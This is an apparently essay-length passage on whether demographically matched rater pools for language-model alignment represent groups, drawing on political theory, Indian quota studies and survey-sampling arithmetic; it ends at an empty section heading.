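Disagreement within a group is sometimes concentrated in a subgroup, as with gay and lesbian Latinos. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for the way categories such as race and sex combine to put people in positions that neither category describes alone. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court would not let them combine race and sex discrimination into one claim, and it noted that the company had hired women, although those women were white. A recruiter of raters can overlook Black women in the same way by filling the quota for women with white women and the quota for Black people with men.

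Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that developers cannot represent people with a combination of traits by adding the single traits together afterwards. Their example is models that play video game characters. Being old and poor might together make someone wary of authority, but combining a model trained on old people's preferences with one trained on working-class people's preferences would not necessarily reproduce that wariness. Peter and Devlin also worry that a developer who trusted the combined model would see no need to involve old working-class people. Setting a quota for every combination of traits would not solve the problem either, because the combinations soon outnumber the raters.

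In *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999), a study of Black American politics during the AIDS epidemic, the political scientist Cathy Cohen explains why some subgroups fare worse than others. Many Black leaders and organisations responded slowly to the disease. Many of the people it affected were gay men or injected drugs, and leaders who wanted to present Black Americans as respectable kept their distance. Cohen calls this secondary marginalisation, in which the better-off members of a marginal group use their control of its resources and public image to push its most vulnerable members aside. Leaders more readily took up causes that seemed to concern all Black people than causes that concerned only some.

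Averaging ratings can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model on what Black raters find offensive on average, the model may learn to allow an insult that mainly hurts gay Black men. Their ratings would be in the data, but straight Black raters would outvote them, just as other raters would outvote Black raters in an average of the whole pool.

Suzanne Dovi, another political theorist, argued in a 2002 article that "just any woman, Black, or Latino" will not do as a representative. In Dovi's view, the reasons for wanting representatives from a disadvantaged group are also standards for choosing among its members, and some members meet them better than others. Dovi prefers people who have strong mutual relationships with the group's most dispossessed subgroups.

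A sign-up form does not record relationships like these. A developer could look for them by recruiting through community organisations, but people active in such organisations probably hold different opinions from the rest of the group. A pool that met Dovi's standard might therefore be good at spotting harms to vulnerable people but bad at measuring what the whole group thinks.

### Who is already in the room

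Most developers take whichever members of a group have signed up, rather than choosing among them. Táíwò, a Black philosopher, illustrates the problem in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). A freelance journalist named Helen gave up an article because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and offered Táíwò her notes. But Táíwò had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that separated Táíwò from the people in that neighbourhood also made a journalist likely to offer Táíwò the story on their behalf.

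Táíwò argues that people reach influential rooms, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, through a series of earlier advantages, so the members of a group who get there differ systematically from those who don't. If everyone in the room then defers to them, the group's best-off members gain control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls elite capture. American immigration law also selected for advantage, by favouring skilled workers such as Táíwò's parents. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans hold advanced degrees, while 82 million people in Nigeria live on less than a dollar a day. A developer who looks for Nigerian opinion on an English-language crowdwork site makes a similar but less extreme selection.

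Táíwò grants that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present, and that deference may be the best option if nobody can change who is in the room. A quota filled from an online panel can be defended in the same way, since it could still be better than no quota. Táíwò objects that people settle for deference instead of trying to change who is in the room.

The essay's example of building one comes from Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the tap water was safe after the city changed its supply in 2014. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect the residents. They worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and exposed the lead contamination that the state's figures had concealed. The equivalent for AI would be a community that writes its own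 test questions and has the technical help to run them, instead of scoring answers that a company has chosen.

Peter and Devlin suggest going further in some settings by having communities train their own small add-ons to a language model, license them to companies and withdraw them if a company misuses them. A faction that dislikes the result could split off and train its own. This would give communities a power that raters lack. By comparison, Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project in its later models. But a community would also need people to run the project, and Cohen's account of Black leaders during the AIDS epidemic is a reason to ask who they would be.

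### Asking raters about themselves or about their group

A developer can ask the same raters what they think or what people like them would think. The second question yields each rater's estimate of the group's opinion, which can be wrong. Raters may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Peter and Devlin cite research on paid annotation work in which raters put what they believed the client expected ahead of their own views.

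*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and language models estimate a group's opinion. About 55 American women and 54 American men had said how toxic they personally found each of 120 online comments, and the researchers added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. They treated the share of a group that called a comment toxic as the correct answer. Separate sets of people then estimated that share, some for their own group and some for another. The researchers also asked a range of language models to estimate it, without giving them the ratings.

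They measured accuracy by squared error, the square of the gap between the estimate and the correct share. For an average of k estimates, the expected squared error is

error = b² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Here b is the estimators' average bias, V is how much single estimates vary around that bias, and ρ is the correlation between different estimators' mistakes. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so a developer cannot correct a wrong idea of a group by asking more people who share it.

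A single estimate from one of the main GPT models tested was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object to a comment. Belonging to the group made their estimates more accurate, but by different amounts. Women were much worse than men at estimating men's judgements, while men were at less of a disadvantage when estimating women's.

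For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This mainly shows how little a developer can learn about a group from so few raters. If 60 percent of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points, so a model could be that far off and still match them.

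An estimator can also score well by knowing what offends people in general, without knowing anything about a particular group. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether estimators could predict how far two groups would differ on each comment. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For women and men, people estimating their own group scored 0.27, people estimating the other group scored 0.35, and the best model scored 0.34. The margins of error are wide enough that all three scores could be equal, so there is no sign that belonging to a group helped people see where it differs from the other.

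People did do better than most models on the differences between men and non-binary people. Members scored 0.31, while three of the models scored below 0.08, although GPT-5.1 roughly matched people when it did less step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may do better. This result is also less certain than the one for women and men, because 15 raters are too few to establish the correct answer precisely. If non-binary people split 60 to 40 on a comment, the measured share would typically be off by about 13 points.

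One of the models' mistakes closely resembles essentialism. Given a comment that men are trash, Qwen3 32B estimated that only 42 percent of non-binary people would call it toxic, on the grounds that they were not its target and so would mostly not mind. The actual figure was 89 percent. The model inferred what should offend non-binary people from the definition of the group, whereas the raters were apparently reacting to the hostile tone.

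Models were often less accurate for narrower groups, but not always. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, each with more than 100 safety ratings, error rose for all 16 models as the target group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates and then to Black or Latina female graduates. Part of that rise may come from the benchmark, since fewer raters define the correct answer for a narrower group. Several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from young adults to young men with little education.

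These results suggest that asking a few members what their group thinks does not reliably solve the problem of disagreement, and that a language model will sometimes estimate the group's average opinion better. But both methods provide only an average, so a developer still has to decide what to do about the members who disagree. Amin and colleagues accept that when a decision must be legitimate as well as accurate, the people it affects may have to take part directly.

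### A claim the group can reject

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that others may reject, and judges it by whether the people concerned accept it. Someone tells an audience that a particular person or body stands for a group. Saward distinguishes the claim's picture of the group from the actual people it refers to. A developer that says its raters represent Muslim users is making such a claim, and "Muslim users" is the developer's picture of many people who may not see themselves in it.

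Saward holds that the people represented should have the final say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim to represent a group is provisionally legitimate when there is evidence that the right constituency accepts it under reasonable conditions of judgement. Groups rarely get to judge claims about rater pools, because these claims usually appear in technical documents that regulators, journalists and other researchers read. Most Muslim users, for example, will never learn that anyone has claimed to represent them. A developer could show group members outside the pool how the raters voted and how the model now behaves, ask whether they accept the claim, and publish their objections.

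Those members would probably disagree too, and Saward asks only for "sufficient" acceptance, without specifying how many objectors would defeat a claim. Critics also call this approach a normative dead end. If representatives help to form the preferences of the people they represent, as Saward thinks, the group's acceptance may prove very little. People who have used a chatbot for years may accept its answers as respectful because they have got used to them. Lisa Disch, who defends Saward's general approach, replies that we should examine how people came to their preferences, including who gets to make claims about them and what chance they have to respond. By that standard, giving users a way to challenge how a model treats their group would support a developer's claim more than a more exact quota would.

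## What political quotas have done for the groups they cover

Theorists disagree about who has the standing to speak for a group, but whether the group gains when its members hold office is a question of fact. Some of the best evidence comes from India, which reserves offices for women and for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and has often chosen those offices by rules that work almost like a lottery.

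### Village councils led by women

A 1992 amendment to the Indian constitution required states to reserve a third of village council seats and a third of council head posts for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after wells, roads and public buildings. Officials listed the councils by serial number and reserved the head's post in every third one, then shifted the selection one place down the list at the next election. Serial numbers are unrelated to villages' needs, so later differences between reserved and unreserved councils should be due to the quota.

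Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a drier and poorer district of Rajasthan. They counted the formal requests and complaints that women and men had brought to the council in the previous six months to learn what each group wanted. These may be better evidence than survey answers, which people may choose because they sound respectable, since making a request requires a trip to the council office. They then drew maps with groups of villagers, marking every well, road and school, and asked which ones the council had built or repaired in the past two years.

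The table shows what share of women's and men's requests for public works each item made up, followed by what the councils provided.

| District and item | Women's requests | Men's requests | Councils reserved for a woman head | Other councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum: water sources built or repaired, per village | 31% | 17% | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Birbhum: villages with roads in good condition | 31% | 25% | 41% | 23% |
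| Birbhum: councils with an informal school | 6% | 12% | 67% | 82% |
| Birbhum: irrigation works built or repaired, per village | 4% | 20% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Udaipur: water sources built or repaired, per hamlet | 54% | 43% | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Udaipur: hamlets with roads in good condition | 13% | 23% | 90% | 98% |

The results for roads are the most persuasive evidence here. In Birbhum, women supplied most of the labour for road works and asked for roads more often than men did, and roads were better under women heads. In Udaipur, men travelled to find work and asked for roads more often than women did, and roads were worse under women heads. If women heads were simply more diligent or less corrupt than men, roads should have improved in both places. Irrigation doesn't fit the pattern, because men in Birbhum asked for it far more often than women did, yet the quota made no clear difference to it.

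Women heads did not achieve this by listening harder. When women in a particular village had asked for something, a woman head was no more likely than a man to provide it. Chattopadhyay and Duflo conclude that the women heads built what women in the district generally wanted because they wanted the same things themselves. Their model of a council's decision is

x = αω + (1 − α)μ

Here x is the policy the council carries out, ω is the policy the head prefers, μ is the policy the local elite prefers, and α is the head's power, from 0 to 1. Suppose 0 is the policy that most favours women's priorities and 1 the policy that most favours men's. If the elite wants 0.8 and α is 0.5, the council carries out 0.75 under a male head who wants 0.7, and 0.5 under a female head who wants 0.2. If the typical voter wants 0.5, the woman serves the whole village better, because her preferences offset the elite's.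 If α is 0, it makes no difference who the head is.

The women in Birbhum also differed from male heads in being poorer and less educated. None had led a council before, and 43 percent said their husbands helped them, compared with 13 percent of heads in unreserved councils who had help from a spouse. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared them with narrower sets of male heads: men in councils where the previous head could not stand again, men whose own posts were about to become reserved, and men from disadvantaged castes and tribes, who were about as poor as the women. The results hardly changed. The women heads were not typical of women in the district either, since 80 percent of them could read, compared with about 35 percent of village women. They still moved spending towards what women had asked for, probably because women of different backgrounds all needed water close to home.

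### Seats for disadvantaged castes and tribes

Since 1950, India has reserved seats in its state assemblies for the scheduled castes, once called untouchables, and the scheduled tribes. All voters in a reserved constituency elect the legislator, but only members of the group the seat is reserved for can stand. In *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, Pande (2003) examined what these legislators did for their groups in 16 states between 1960 and 1992.

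States with more members of a group reserve more seats for it, so Pande could not rely on a lottery. But the number of reserved seats changes only after a new census and then an election, so it lags behind the population. Pande used this delay to separate the effect of a group having more legislators from the effect of it having more voters. The method is sound if nothing else that affects spending follows the same timetable, which is harder to guarantee than the randomness of a draw by serial number.

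*From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod, 2026) summarises the published estimates. One extra percentage point of seats for the scheduled castes raised the share of government jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups by about 0.6 points, but did not raise welfare spending on those castes. One extra point of seats for the scheduled tribes raised spending on tribal welfare by 0.8 points but did not change job quotas. Pande attributes the difference to education and geography. The scheduled castes were better educated and lived all over each state, so they had more to gain from jobs, while the scheduled tribes lived close together and could use local housing and services.

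In Pande's 2002 working paper, each extra percentage point of seats reserved for either group also cut education's share of state spending by almost 0.4 percentage points. Many poor members of both groups may have wanted that money spent on schools. Pande had no measure of their wishes comparable to the villagers' requests. The study therefore shows that reserved seats brought the groups targeted benefits, but not that policy moved towards what most of their members wanted.

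Quotas for village council presidents produced weaker results. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied presidencies reserved for castes and tribes in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. In Karnataka, for example, the quota moved down a list of councils ranked by the number of seats reserved for scheduled castes. Councils just above the cut-off in a given election closely resembled those just below it, so the researchers compared those on either side, about 500 councils in all.

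Where councils had no quota, about 27 percent of caste and tribe members had received a job or benefit from the council in the past year. In one analysis in Dunning and Nilekani's online appendix (2012), the quota raised this share by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7. The study therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one. There was also no sign that a quota brought the council's priorities closer to those of caste and tribe members. About 19 percent of them said the council's top spending priority matched their own with a quota, compared with 24 percent without one, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

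The surveys found no clear gain in jobs or benefits, but caste and tribe members were 13 points more likely to say that their groups received priority when the council spent money. Mansbridge had predicted that a group may accept an institution more readily when it sees its own members taking part, and these villagers did think better of their councils in this respect.

The same surveys covered quotas for women presidents, with mixed results. Under a quota, women were 8 points more likely to have a job through the national rural employment scheme and rated the council slightly better at serving women. But they were no more likely to say that the council's top priority matched their own. In Udaipur, where Chattopadhyay and Duflo had found more spending on water under quotas, the share of women who said the priorities matched was 15 points lower under a quota. That estimate is too imprecise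 to overturn the earlier finding, and a villager's impression of a council's priorities is a weaker measure than a count of its wells. Still, it is a reason not to treat the earlier finding as settled for all of India.

### Parties, voters and the people who win the seats

Dunning and Nilekani think party loyalty explains much of their result. Indian parties often include several castes, and a president who wants the party's support has to reward its members, whatever their caste. In Karnataka, members of the president's party were 11.5 percentage points more likely than other villagers to have received a job or benefit. The gap was about 3 points in Rajasthan and 2 in Bihar. But villagers were not randomly assigned to parties, and some may have joined the president's party because it had helped them.

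An experiment described in Kopas's *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* avoids that problem. Researchers read villagers a speech by an invented candidate, varying the candidate's caste and party at random. Sharing a villager's party won the candidate more votes than sharing the villager's caste. Villagers expected about as much help from a candidate of their own party as from one of their own caste.

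The effect of a quota also depends on who votes. In *Development from Representation?*, Jensenius (2015) compared similar constituencies with and without reserved seats across 15 Indian states and found that 30 years of quotas had made no detectable difference to development, or to how much of it reached the scheduled castes. In *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes*, a column for Ideas for India, Jensenius explains that this is partly because members of scheduled castes are usually a minority of voters even in reserved seats. A legislator who worked mainly for them would risk losing other voters' support and the party's renomination.

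In 1932 B. R. Ambedkar, a leader of the castes then called untouchable, wanted them to elect their own representatives separately. Gandhi objected that this would divide them from other Hindus, and the resulting compromise reserved seats for them but let all voters choose who filled those seats. Jensenius argues that this system made politicians from these castes agents of their parties rather than of their group.

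If the electorate is the obstacle, quotas should do more for groups that make up most of it, and they do for tribes. Tribes are a majority in roughly half the assembly seats reserved for them. *Representation and Development Across Groups* examines the Scheduled Areas, where the law permanently reserves half the seats on local councils, and the councils' leadership, for tribes. Using data on nearly a quarter of a million villages, it finds that these quotas brought tribes significant benefits from the rural employment scheme. Women's quotas may have worked in Birbhum and Udaipur for a related reason, since women are about half of the voters everywhere and a new well near the house is useful to their families too.

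Caste quotas can have effects under the right conditions. Owens and colleagues confirm that reserved constituencies developed no faster than others up to 2011. But in 2010 India made primary education compulsory and required private schools to give a quarter of their primary places to poor and minority children. After that, private enrolment rose by 1.6 points more in reserved constituencies, and by 0.8 points more among scheduled-caste children. The national law had already set the goal, so legislators only had to see it carried out. Legislators in reserved constituencies were also younger and more often female than others, so caste may not fully explain the difference. *From Reservation to Transformation* (Ahmed, 2025) likewise finds that caste quotas drawn up in 2008 raised school enrolment and business ownership among the castes they covered.

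Research on gender quotas in other countries also treats parties as central. In *Making Gender Salient* (2022), the political scientist Ana Catalano Weeks argues that quota laws change policy mainly on questions that divide women from men but not left from right, such as how far the state should help mothers stay in work. On those questions, parties have no established position for a new legislator to defend. Amanda Clayton, who also studies quotas, writes in a review of the book that few works have demonstrated so completely that quotas matter.

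### Office-holders and raters

Women heads changed spending by acting on their own preferences, without needing to consult other women or think of themselves as representatives. This is the most useful finding for defenders of demographic sampling, because raters also act on their own preferences. If a group's members share a preference that others lack, adding raters from that group should move the ratings toward that preference.

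Raters also avoid some of the pressures that weakened caste quotas, because they score answers in private and don't have to please a party or win over a majority of voters from outside their group. The weak results for caste politicians are therefore poor evidence that raters from a disadvantaged group would rate like everyone else. But the developer's role is somewhat like a party leadership's, since it recruits raters, instructs them and decides whether to keep them. OpenAI, for example, screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers, much as a party selects candidates for loyalty.

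The main difference is power. An Indian council decides by majority vote, and its head has one vote and no veto. About a third of ordinary council seats were reserved for women whether or not the head's post was. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared councils that all had many women members, and the difference they found came from having a woman as head. The head is the only full-time member and holds the office hours at which villagers make requests. Duflo (2005), in *Why Political Reservations?*, adds that councils supervise civil servants and decide who qualifies for welfare payments.

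West Bengal had already tried reserving only the ordinary seats for women. From 1993 women made up 36 percent of councillors, but they headed just 196 of 3,324 councils, and people considered the experiment a disappointment because only the head had real power. Ordinary seats did have some effect in Rajasthan, where more women took part in village meetings if their own councillor's seat was reserved for a woman. But a rater has less power than even an ordinary councillor, who can speak in a meeting and ask for an item to go into the budget.

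In the formula for a council's decision, replacing a male head with a woman transfers all of α at once, and in Birbhum the number of new or repaired water sources rose by about 60 percent. By contrast, each rater in a pool of 100 has a weight of only 0.01 if all scores count equally. If 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men prefer a certain answer, increasing women's share of the pool from 30 to 50 percent raises overall support for that answer from 53 to 55 percent.

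Minority legislators can get more than their share of seats would otherwise bring them by bargaining, for example by trading their votes on one bill for support on another. In Pande's model, reserved seats bring a minority targeted benefits only if legislators share influence in this way, and bring none if the majority always gets what it wants. Raters work alone, so they cannot trade. A rater who cares intensely about insults to a religion and hardly at all about the tone of cooking advice cannot give up influence over the cooking advice to gain influence over the insults.

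Office-holders also draw other people into politics. In Birbhum, women had brought a request or complaint to the council head in the previous six months in 20 percent of villages where the head was a woman, compared with 11 percent of villages with unreserved councils. Udaipur showed no such difference. Users cannot contact raters, so raters do not have this effect.

Finally, the Indian studies mostly measured material interests. Women in Birbhum asked for water because they were the ones who fetched it, and a well helps them regardless of their opinions. Whether a chatbot should joke about scripture is a question of values, and members of a religion may disagree about it even if their daily lives are similar. Quotas worked best where a group's members needed the same thing, but many of the questions put to raters are not about shared needs.

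## What a demographic quota can and cannot correct in a sample

The more the members of a group agree with one another and differ from everyone else, the more a demographic quota improves a sample. Survey statisticians worked out the arithmetic long before developers began hiring raters, and it is relevant to both claims about matched pools.

### How a quota reduces chance error

Suppose a developer wants to know the share p of a population who would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If the developer asks n people chosen at random, the share of them who answer yes is an estimate of p, and it varies from one sample to the next with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and p.

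A quota removes part of this variance. Let Wⱼ be group j's share of the population and pⱼ the share of its members who would answer yes. The variance among individuals then splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σ Wⱼ (pⱼ − p)²

The sum containing pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) measures disagreement within the groups. The sum containing (pⱼ − p)² measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average. Dividing the second sum by p(1 − p) gives the between-group share of variance. This share is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if every group is unanimous but the groups disagree.

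In proportional stratified sampling, the developer draws nWⱼ people at random from group j, so the estimate for that group has a variance of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/(nWⱼ). The overall estimate gives the group a weight of Wⱼ. Weights count as squares in a variance, so the group contributes Wⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n. Adding up these contributions leaves only the disagreement inside the groups, divided by n:

variance with a quota = (1 − between-group share) × p(1 − p)/n

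*Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) gives an equivalent formula for draws that can pick the same person twice, a possibility that hardly matters in a large population. The differences between groups drop out of the formula because the quota fixes how many people come from each group, so no group can be overrepresented by chance.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other favour some answer. Half the population then favours it, so the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25. The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The remaining 0.01 comes from the difference between the groups, so the between-group share is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. With 100 raters, a quota reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.9 percentage points, as would hiring four more raters at random.

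Even with a gap of 20 points between two groups, most of the disagreement is within the groups. Two people from the same group disagree 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for two people from different groups. When the groups are equal in size and the population is evenly split on the question, as here, the share of variance between groups is the square of the gap, or 4 percent. A quota would halve the standard error only if the gap were about 87 points.

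### Wrong proportions and unusual volunteers

Quotas help more when the pool's proportions are wrong. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other are in favour of a proposal. If 80 percent of the raters come from the first group, the estimate will average 56 percent instead of 50, however many raters the developer hires. The error is the first group's excess share of the pool, 30 points, multiplied by the 20-point gap between the groups, and a quota removes it. Nine in ten of InstructGPT's raters had a degree, so a quota on education could have noticeably changed the results on any question where graduates disagree with other people.

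A quota does not correct for selection within groups, which is the difference between members who take part and those who do not. Suppose volunteers are 10 points more favourable than the rest of their group, so that 70 percent of raters from one group and 50 percent from the other are in favour. The table compares the resulting estimates with the true figure of 50 percent.

| Make-up of the pool | Volunteers | Estimate without a quota | Estimate with a quota |
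|---|---|---|---|
| 80% from the more favourable group | Typical of their groups | 56% | 50% |
| Half from each group | 10 points too favourable | 60% | 60% |
| 80% from the more favourable group | 10 points too favourable | 66% | 60% |
| 20% from the more favourable group | 10 points too favourable | 54% | 60% |

In the last row, the quota makes the estimate worse because the wrong proportions had been offsetting some of the volunteers' bias. With a 10-point bias, even a million raters would give no more accurate an estimate for the population than 25 people chosen at random.

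### The few raters from one group

The claim about the group is weaker still, because it relies on fewer people. In the hypothetical town, where the minority group was split 60 to 40, there was about a 32 percent chance that most of its five raters would hold the group's less common view. For three raters, the chance is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or about 35 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent would take about 65 raters chosen at random from the group.

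Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) explain in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, that large labelling projects often get about three ratings per item across thousands of items. They add that the raters of a single item cannot be representative unless the whole sample rates it. If a group makes up 10 percent of a perfectly matched pool and each item goes to three raters at random, about 73 percent of items will have no rater from the group. The pool's overall make-up can still affect a model trained on all the items, because the model learns from many similar items together. Matching can therefore support the population claim even when no single item has a matched set of raters.

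Proportional quotas are also a poor way to learn about a small group. A minority that makes up 10 percent of the population gets 10 places in a sample of 100. If its members split 60 to 40 on a question, the standard error of the minority's estimate is about 15 points. Giving the minority 50 of the 100 places would reduce this to about 7 points, and the developer could then weight its answers down when estimating the population's average. But if everyone else is just as divided, the standard error for the population would rise from 4.9 to 6.3 points. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade precision about the population against precision about the minority.

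Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. They estimated how polite or offensive different age groups found a set of texts, using a language model's ratings corrected with a small number of human ratings. Their method collects more human ratings from the groups whose views the model predicts worst. With GPT-5.2, this was people aged 50 and over. On politeness, dividing the human ratings evenly gave this group an average of 9.2, while the new method gave it 12.2 and reduced the error in its estimated average from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the error averaged over all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points on politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 on offensiveness.

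### Crossing several attributes

The variance formula assumes that the quota sorts people into a single set of groups. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), a paper on choosing citizens' panels by lot, likewise describes plain stratified sampling as limited to one attribute with exact quotas. A developer with several attributes can combine them into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and draw from each. But two sexes, six age bands, five ethnic groups, four regions and four levels of education make 960 cells. Sana and colleagues matched their panel of 145 on seven attributes. If each attribute had only three categories, there would be 2,187 cells, or about 15 for every place on the panel. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes this growth as exponential and concludes that no panel could satisfy every quota at once.

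Setting quotas for one attribute at a time avoids this problem but can miss a disagreement entirely. Suppose young women and old men favour an answer 60 to 40, while old women and young men oppose it 60 to 40, and all four cells are the same size. Overall, women are evenly split, and so are men, young people and old people. The between-group share is 0.04 for the four cells but zero for sex and zero for age, so separate quotas on sex and age would not make the estimate more precise.

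### The stratification theorem

Developers rarely know in advance which opinions will matter, and a quota on age might conceivably make some other division of opinion harder to represent. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, proved that the harm is tiny if the organiser draws at random from the whole population. Let n be the size of the population, k the size of the panel, and M any set of people, such as those who hold a certain opinion. The organiser divides the population into strata, the groups from which it draws separately, and gives everyone the same chance of selection, k/n. If every stratum is large enough to deserve at least one seat, and the organiser rounds seats in the way described below, then

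variance with strata ≤ (n − 1)/(n − k) × variance without strata

The variance here is the variance in the number of panel members from M. The factor is about 1.00003 for the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose 99 members came from the whole country. It would be 1.05 for a panel of 50 drawn from only 1,000 people.

The worst case is an opinion that is equally common in every stratum, because the between-group share is then zero and the strata cannot help. Klaassen and Lenstra explain why stratifying can even make the sample slightly less accurate in this case. An ordinary lottery never picks the same person twice, which makes it a little more accurate than a series of independent draws. This advantage grows with the size of the draw and disappears when only one person is drawn, so splitting a large draw into many small ones loses some of it.

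Gölz (2019), in *Paper: No Stratification Without Representation*, a blog post about the theorem, notes that women's exact share of the Irish assembly would have been 50.66 seats. The organiser has to give them 50 seats in some draws and 51 in others, and careless rounding over many strata can add more variance than the strata remove. Benadè and colleagues solve this by imagining the population standing in a line, one stratum after another, and cutting the line into k equal blocks that each supply one panel member. If a block lies inside a single stratum, that stratum gets the seat. If it straddles two, a lottery decides between them, with odds that match how much of the block each stratum fills. Rounding then loses at most half of the variance reduction that the strata could achieve when every stratum's exact share is at least two seats, and at most a tenth when every share is at least ten.

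Strata reduce the variance substantially only if they correlate with the opinion. Benadè and colleagues also proved that when two methods both give everyone an equal chance of selection, one can represent some set of people more reliably than the other only by representing another set less reliably.

They tested strata with simulated panels of 50, using data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They expressed each improvement as the number of extra members an ordinary lottery would need to match it. Dividing people by randomly ordered lists of 14 features matched adding an average of 1.5 members in the 2014 data and 4 in the 2016 data. A few outliers raised the 2016 average, and most divisions matched adding about one member.

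One of the three researchers then designed strata by hand without knowing which opinions the team would test. These strata did better than the lottery on every opinion, and clearly better than a simple division by sex and race. But the between-group share was only about 15 percent on whether the government should reduce income inequality, and under 4 percent on whether the country spends too little on parks. The team counted party affiliation and religion as demographic features, so quotas on age, sex and ethnicity alone would probably achieve less.

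Saving a few seats matters to the organiser of an assembly, since the Irish one cost roughly €10,000 per member. Raters cost far less, so a developer can usually get the same precision by hiring a few more. The stronger statistical reason for a quota is to correct a sample that has demographic groups in the wrong proportions.

Demographic quotas sometimes do not improve a sample's precision. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) simulated panels of 40 drawn from 1,151 people and measured how closely each panel's spread of concern about climate change matched the pool's. Panels selected with seven demographic quotas matched the pool no more closely than panels selected by lottery, but adding a quota on climate concern cut the error by about 62 percent.

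A lottery also covers traits left out of a quota. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti et al., 2025) shows that a large enough random panel will probably resemble the population on many features at once, whatever those features are. The required panel size does not depend on the size of the population. It increases only slightly when the number of features doubles, but roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The paper leaves open how demographic quotas would change these results.

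These guarantees require a random draw from the whole population. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020) point out that only some people invited to a citizens' panel agree to join, and that the rate of agreement varies by demographic group. Quotas can correct for this variation between groups, but they cannot make the people who agree resemble the members of their group who refused.

### What happens when people choose to take part

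Most rater pools are recruited much like opt-in surveys, whose participants sign up for a panel or click on an invitation. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, bought opt-in samples of more than 10,000 people from each of three companies and asked them to meet the same demographic quotas. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys.

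Despite the quotas, the samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The researchers then corrected the remaining imbalances in age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. This reduced the average error only to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christian identity to the weighting removed another 1.4 points on average. The best method they tried still left an error of 6 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 people to 8,000 made almost no difference.

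People who sign up for surveys are probably more inclined to vote and volunteer than others of the same age, sex and education. The samples' largest errors were overstating turnout in the 2014 elections by 32 points and the share of adults who had volunteered in the past year by 29, though some participants may have falsely claimed to have voted. On questions of political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. With one of the more elaborate methods, demographic weighting reduced this error by 2.9 points, and adding the political variables reduced it by another 8.8.

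Weighting made the estimates about personal finances worse, much as the quota did in the last row of the table above. The participants were poorer than the public but better educated. The weights corrected for education by counting graduates less, which made the weighted sample even poorer.

The benchmarks cover behaviour and circumstances, because no government survey records the public's true values. For opinions, Mercer and colleagues could only observe how much weighting changed the estimates. Demographic weighting hardly changed estimates of partisan opinions. Adding the political variables lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, from 51 to 46 percent. It also lowered the estimated share who saw a lot of discrimination against Black people from 58 to 55 percent. But the estimated share who thought the economic system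 unfairly favours powerful interests was 72 percent under either weighting. Selection within groups therefore seems to affect some opinions much more than others, and a developer can't tell which from a table of raters' demographics.

In Pew's results, estimates for Hispanic adults were the least accurate of any subgroup, with an average error of about 10 points even after demographic and political weighting. The Hispanic participants evidently differed from Hispanic adults in general, so filling a quota with more people like them would not have represented the group.

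### Why a large pool does not solve the problem

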